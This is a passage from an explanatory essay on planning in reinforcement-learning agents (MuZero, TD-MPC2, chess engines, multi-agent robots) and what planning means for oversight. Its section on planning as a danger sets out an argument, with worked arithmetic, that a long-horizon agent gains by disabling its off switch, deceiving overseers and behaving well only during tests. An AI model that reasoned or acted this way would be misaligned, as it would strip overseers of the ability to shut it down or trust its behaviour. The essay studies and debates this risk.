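With much more training, the differences nearly disappear. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) reached 97% with MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, close to the 99% that Guez and colleagues reached with DRC. The two studies trained their agents differently, so this small gap is weak evidence that DRC is better, but an agent with no explicit model can clearly rival one that searches. Thinker's main advantage over DRC is that it learns from less experience, which matters more for a robot, which wears out, than for a game that a computer can easily replay.

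### Planning while learning and planning while acting

An agent that plans at decision time searches before it acts, as MuZero does. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with background planning, in which an agent uses its model to improve itself while it isn't interacting with the real environment. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes some background methods as amortizing imagination into a policy. Such an agent runs simulations during training but not when it acts, so an overseer has no plan to read.

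MuZero uses search to pick its moves and to train its policy network to favor the moves that search ranked highest. Hamrick and colleagues separated these effects by removing search from different stages. They used eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robots. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
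|---|---|
| Nowhere (training looked one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

About 80% of the improvement came from search during training. A developer could therefore train an agent with search, remove the search before deployment, and typically lose about a tenth of the performance. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, where search after training made a large difference. Removing the search would save a lot of computation, but it would also remove the plan an overseer wanted to read.

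Extra search did not reliably improve performance. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations per move to 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual setting. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised scores by only about 2 points.

Planning also gave limited help in unfamiliar places. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly, and search with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below agents trained directly on the new mazes. The planner in the parcel example adapted at once because it could add up the cost of each route exactly. MuZero has to estimate the value of the position where its search stops, and those estimates can be wrong in a maze it has never seen.

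### Newer results from robot control

Search after training matters more in some recent tests of simulated robots. At each step, TD-MPC2, a widely used planner, samples 512 possible action sequences, simulates them in its world model, shifts its sampling toward the best ones and repeats. It then executes one action and starts again. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) estimates that this requires predicting about 9,200 hidden states per action.

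In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) compared this planner with two networks that act without searching: the policy network that TD-MPC2 trains to guide its search, and a small network they trained to imitate the planner's choices.

| Benchmark | Planner | Its own policy network | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (moving simulated bodies), average return | 820 | 560 | 623 |
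| Meta-World (tasks for a robot arm), success | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| MyoSuite (control of simulated muscles), success | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| ManiSkill2 (handling objects), success | 65% | 48% | 19% |

The ManiSkill2 figures are very uncertain, with margins of error of about 40 to 55 points. On DMControl, the planner took 27 milliseconds per step and the networks about 2, or roughly 37 decisions a second compared with 500. Reducing the search from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the return to 639 and hardly changed the time.

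*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) also reports a gap between TD-MPC2's planner and its policy network. The gap may be partly due to how the network learns. MuZero's policy learns to copy the results of search, whereas TD-MPC2's learns to choose actions with high estimated value. A policy network trained by imitation closed some of the gap on DMControl and most of it on MyoSuite, so some of the apparent benefit of search can come from a poorly trained policy.

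Agents that don't plan at decision time can also do well. SAC, a model-free method, scored 631 on DMControl but matched the planner on Meta-World and nearly matched it on MyoSuite, at 38%. DreamerV3, which uses its world model only during training, scored 735 on DMControl, 70% on Meta-World and 14% on MyoSuite. TD-MPC2 also depends on collecting new experience as it learns. *Inference Time Policy Optimization* found that TD-MPC2 fell well short of standard methods when it learned from fixed recordings.

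Planning was more useful under disrupted conditions. Goh and colleagues combined noise in the robots' sensors and actions, sudden shoves, altered gravity and random forces in one test. On DMControl, the planner's return fell by 25% and the imitating network's by 35%.

Their own system, Fast-TD-MPC, uses the imitating network in familiar states and the planner in unfamiliar ones. It measures how far the current hidden state is from the states the network usually visits, and plans if the distance exceeds a threshold. At one setting, it planned on 18% of DMControl steps, scored 785, and took about a quarter as long per step as the planner. Under the disturbances, it planned on 45% of steps.

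An overseer of such an agent would usually have no plan to read. The missing plans would be for familiar situations, where past behavior is the best guide to what the agent will do, and the overseer could log the distance to see when the agent switched to planning. But the gate reacts only after the agent has reached an unusual state, so the plan would appear too late for the overseer to foresee the trouble that triggered it.

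A planner also needs a good way to choose between the futures it imagines. *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added planning to fixed policies that control teams of simulated agents. The policy proposed eight joint action sequences, and a world model picked the one with the highest predicted reward. Performance improved in 26 of 30 settings, by an average of 22%, though at least one unusually large gain raises that average. Scoring added 12 milliseconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to generate and score the proposals.

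In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), choosing between imagined robot futures helped much less. A robot model proposed 16 action sequences from each of 64 starting points. Picking one at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, and picking with a learned value estimate succeeded 51.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Always picking the best proposal would have succeeded 59.4% of the time. At 51 of the 64 starting points, all 16 proposals had the same outcome, so the choice made no difference.

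### Strong chess without search

Chess shows how much search can add to a finished network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates one network at 1,658 Elo when it plays its preferred move immediately, and at 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move. The searches take less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

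$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 1,593 points, the network without search should score about one point in 9,600 games against the same network with search. The benefit shrinks as search gets deeper. The last tenfold increase added 137 points, which gives an expected score of 69% against the shallower search.

Other networks play very well without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind network that learned to approximate Stockfish 16, a conventional search-based chess engine, but did not fully match it. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) report that it rated only 2,299 in a tournament against engines, so its strength depends heavily on its opponents. A newer network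 from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero won all five games against a player rated above 2,100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

Much of these networks' skill comes from earlier search. DeepMind's network learned from a search-based engine, and Leela's learn to predict how often a tree search visits each move. As with MuZero, planning during training can produce a strong agent that makes no explicit plan when it acts.

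Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network by having it play against itself without search, which raised its accuracy on chess puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9% without weakening its play. Training on puzzles alone improved puzzle accuracy more but lowered the network's strength in games by about 260 Elo, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of what a network loses by not searching.

The strongest chess engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that a better network design added more than 100 Elo to Leela, and that versions using it beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Leela continued to search with the new network, so developers can improve an engine's network and keep its search.

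A chess network without search may also plan implicitly. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that Leela's networks represent good future moves, and that in some puzzles a smaller network finds the winning move in its middle layers but then outputs a safer one instead. An overseer who decoded only the middle layers would forecast the wrong move in those puzzles.

### What it costs to keep a plan

Making a plan doesn't commit an agent to it, and commitment has its own effect on reward. For the agent that Coad and colleagues built, this effect depends on ε, the loss of estimated value that the agent accepts before it drops a stored action. A higher ε keeps old plans in use longer but usually lowers reward.

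To compare tasks, they expressed the tolerance as a fraction *c* of the difference in reward between a trained agent and a random one. The limit of 50ε on the total loss then becomes 50*c* times that difference. A tolerance of 0.001 guarantees a loss of no more than 5% of the difference, and 0.01 no more than 50%. The guarantee is useful only for small tolerances, because at 0.02 the limit reaches 100% and the agent could do as badly as a random one.

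The loss in reward depended on the task. Coad and colleagues applied the rule during training. With tolerances below 0.01, the simulated lunar lander learned about as quickly as usual and fixed its actions about 5 steps ahead. At 0.1, its plans lasted much longer, but it never earned as much reward as the ordinary agent. The humanoid, at 0.1, did no better than a random agent. With smaller tolerances, it learned to walk but earned only about three quarters of the usual reward. Coad and colleagues suspect that more complex bodies lose more reward because their movements are harder to model. The humanoid's state has 44 numbers, compared with 8 for the lander.

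These agents gained nothing from keeping their plans, because nobody else in the simulation was relying on them. When several robots share a space, each robot plans around what it expects the others to do. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, used this to make robots easier to anticipate. Each robot applies a prediction model to itself, to estimate what the others expect of it, and pays a penalty for planning something different. It minimizes

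$$J=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[J_k+\gamma^k\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_k)\Big]$$

*J*ₖ is the ordinary cost at step *k*, *q*ₖ describes where the robot plans to be, and *p*ₖ describes where the model predicts it will be. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, and γᵏ reduces it for later steps, where predictions are likely to change. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread σ and their centers are a distance *d* apart, the divergence is *d*²/(2σ²), so doubling the distance quadruples the penalty.

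In one test, robots at the corners of a square had to swap places with the robots opposite. They could all pass on the left or all on the right, but mixing the two would cause trouble. The penalty made them settle on the same side sooner. The average change in a robot's plan from one step to the next fell from 2.12 to 0.52, so a person reading the plan would also have found it more dependable.

The penalty also prevented deadlocks between simulated cars. Without it, cars got stuck in 30% of runs at a junction and 73% of runs where two lanes merged. With it, no cars got stuck, and they traveled more than 50% farther. But their plans changed more from step to step, partly because the model's predictions didn't always follow the road. Deadlocked cars probably had little reason to change their plans, which would make the penalty look worse in this comparison.

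The penalty helps even when only one car uses it. Chiva Gil and colleagues replayed four scenes of recorded human traffic with their planner driving one car. Without the penalty, that car collided in 27% to 87% of runs, depending on the scene. A moderate penalty eliminated the collisions. These collision rates don't apply to real roads because the recorded cars couldn't react, but driving as people expected evidently kept the planner's predictions more accurate.

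A heavier penalty made the car travel less far in all four scenes and caused collisions in 23% of runs in one of them. In another test, with two possible goals, an observer initially believed that a robot was probably heading for the wrong one. With a very large penalty, the robot behaved as the observer mistakenly expected and never reached its own goal. Meeting people's expectations can therefore make up for the performance a robot loses by doing so when people plan around it, but only if those expectations are reasonable.

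### Planning as a source of danger

Planning may also give an agent reasons to resist its overseers. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that sufficiently capable long-term planning agents would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

An agent that counts reward over enough future steps can have an incentive to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Suppose an agent earns one point per step, and its operators will switch it off after 20 steps. It could disable the switch, but this would take 5 steps, during which it would earn nothing. If the agent counts reward over the next 10 steps, leaving the switch alone earns 10 points and disabling it earns 5. Over 100 steps, the totals are 20 and 95. Disabling the switch earns more whenever the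 agent counts more than 25 steps.

Cohen and colleagues also think that tests are unlikely to reveal the problem in capable agents. An agent that plans far enough ahead could behave well during a test if doing so would lead to more freedom later. A test that gave it a real chance to escape control would be more informative but might not be safe. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

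Their case is a three-page theoretical argument with no experiment. The Sokoban, chess and robot studies can't settle it, because none of those agents could affect whether people switched them off. But the chess results do support the worry that search can make an agent much more capable after training. A regulator who looked only at the computing power used in training would treat the chess network as equally capable at a rating of 1,658 and at 3,251. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by their autonomous sequences of actions instead.

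The objection also applies to agents that don't search. Cohen and colleagues include reinforcement learning agents in general, and a model-free agent can learn to value reward far in the future. An agent that searches only a few moves ahead can have a long horizon too, because in a system like MuZero the value estimate at the end of each rollout covers all the reward still to come. If such an agent planned to disable its switch, an overseer might see the five steps for doing so but not the reason for them, which would be hidden in the value estimate. Choosing a reactive agent would remove the visible steps but not necessarily the incentive to disable the switch.

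### Planning as a way to impose limits

The opposing argument is that an agent that plans at run time is easier to control, because designers can restrict which plans it may choose. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls his version of this idea objective-driven AI. The agent uses a world model to find actions that achieve a goal, and its designers add guardrails that every plan must satisfy. If *C* is the cost of a predicted state *ŝ* and *G* is a safety measure that must not rise above zero, the agent solves

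$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_H}\ \sum_{k=1}^{H}C(\hat s_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\hat s_k)\le 0\ \text{ for every } k$$

Designers could change *G* without retraining the agent, for example to keep a delivery robot out of a street that has just closed. With a reactive agent, they would have to retrain the policy or add a separate program to block its actions.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026) tests a recent planner of this type. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's design for a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next observation instead of the full image. The model keeps learning after deployment, but the part that scores plans stays fixed, so the agent can correct its predictions without changing its goal. This helps because wrong predictions can lead to bad choices even when the goal is right. In examples where the environment had changed, the old model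 scored the worse of two plans higher, while the updated model ranked them correctly.

The experiment supports separating predictions from goals, but it doesn't test guardrails. The part that scores plans is a trained network, not a rule that a person can read. The model also predicts compressed descriptions, so designers would need a way to recognize a dangerous state in those descriptions before they could forbid it.

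Planners for robots and cars provide more direct evidence. Chiva Gil and colleagues' robots had to keep the estimated probability of a collision below a set limit. When swapping places, they violated their safety limits only once or twice in 50 runs of each task without the penalty for surprising others, and never with it. In recorded traffic, however, the planner often crashed without the penalty, even though it included collision avoidance. A safety constraint applies to the states that the planner predicts, so it can't prevent a collision that the planner doesn't foresee.

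New guardrails could make this problem worse. He et al. found that MuZero's model is least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. If a new rule forbids the agent's usual actions, it must choose among actions whose consequences it predicts poorly. Its value estimates may also reflect the rewards it learned before the rule existed, so a plan can satisfy the rule for the next few seconds and still lead to an outcome the rule was meant to prevent.

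The evidence for guardrails comes from hazards that designers can define and a model can predict a few seconds ahead. For example, a program can measure the distance between two cars. To forbid the deception that worries Cohen and colleagues, designers would need a test for whether a plan deceives the agent's operators, and a world model that predicts what those operators will believe.
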